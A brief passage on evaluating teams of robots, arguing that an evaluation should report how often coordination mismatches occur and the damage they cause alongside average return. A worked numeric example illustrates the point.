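An evaluation should report how often mismatches occur and how much damage they cause, as well as the average return. Suppose one team of robots earns 8 in every meeting, while another earns 10 in 80% of meetings and nothing in the rest. Both average 8. If each failed meeting also causes damage worth 20, the second team's average falls to 4.
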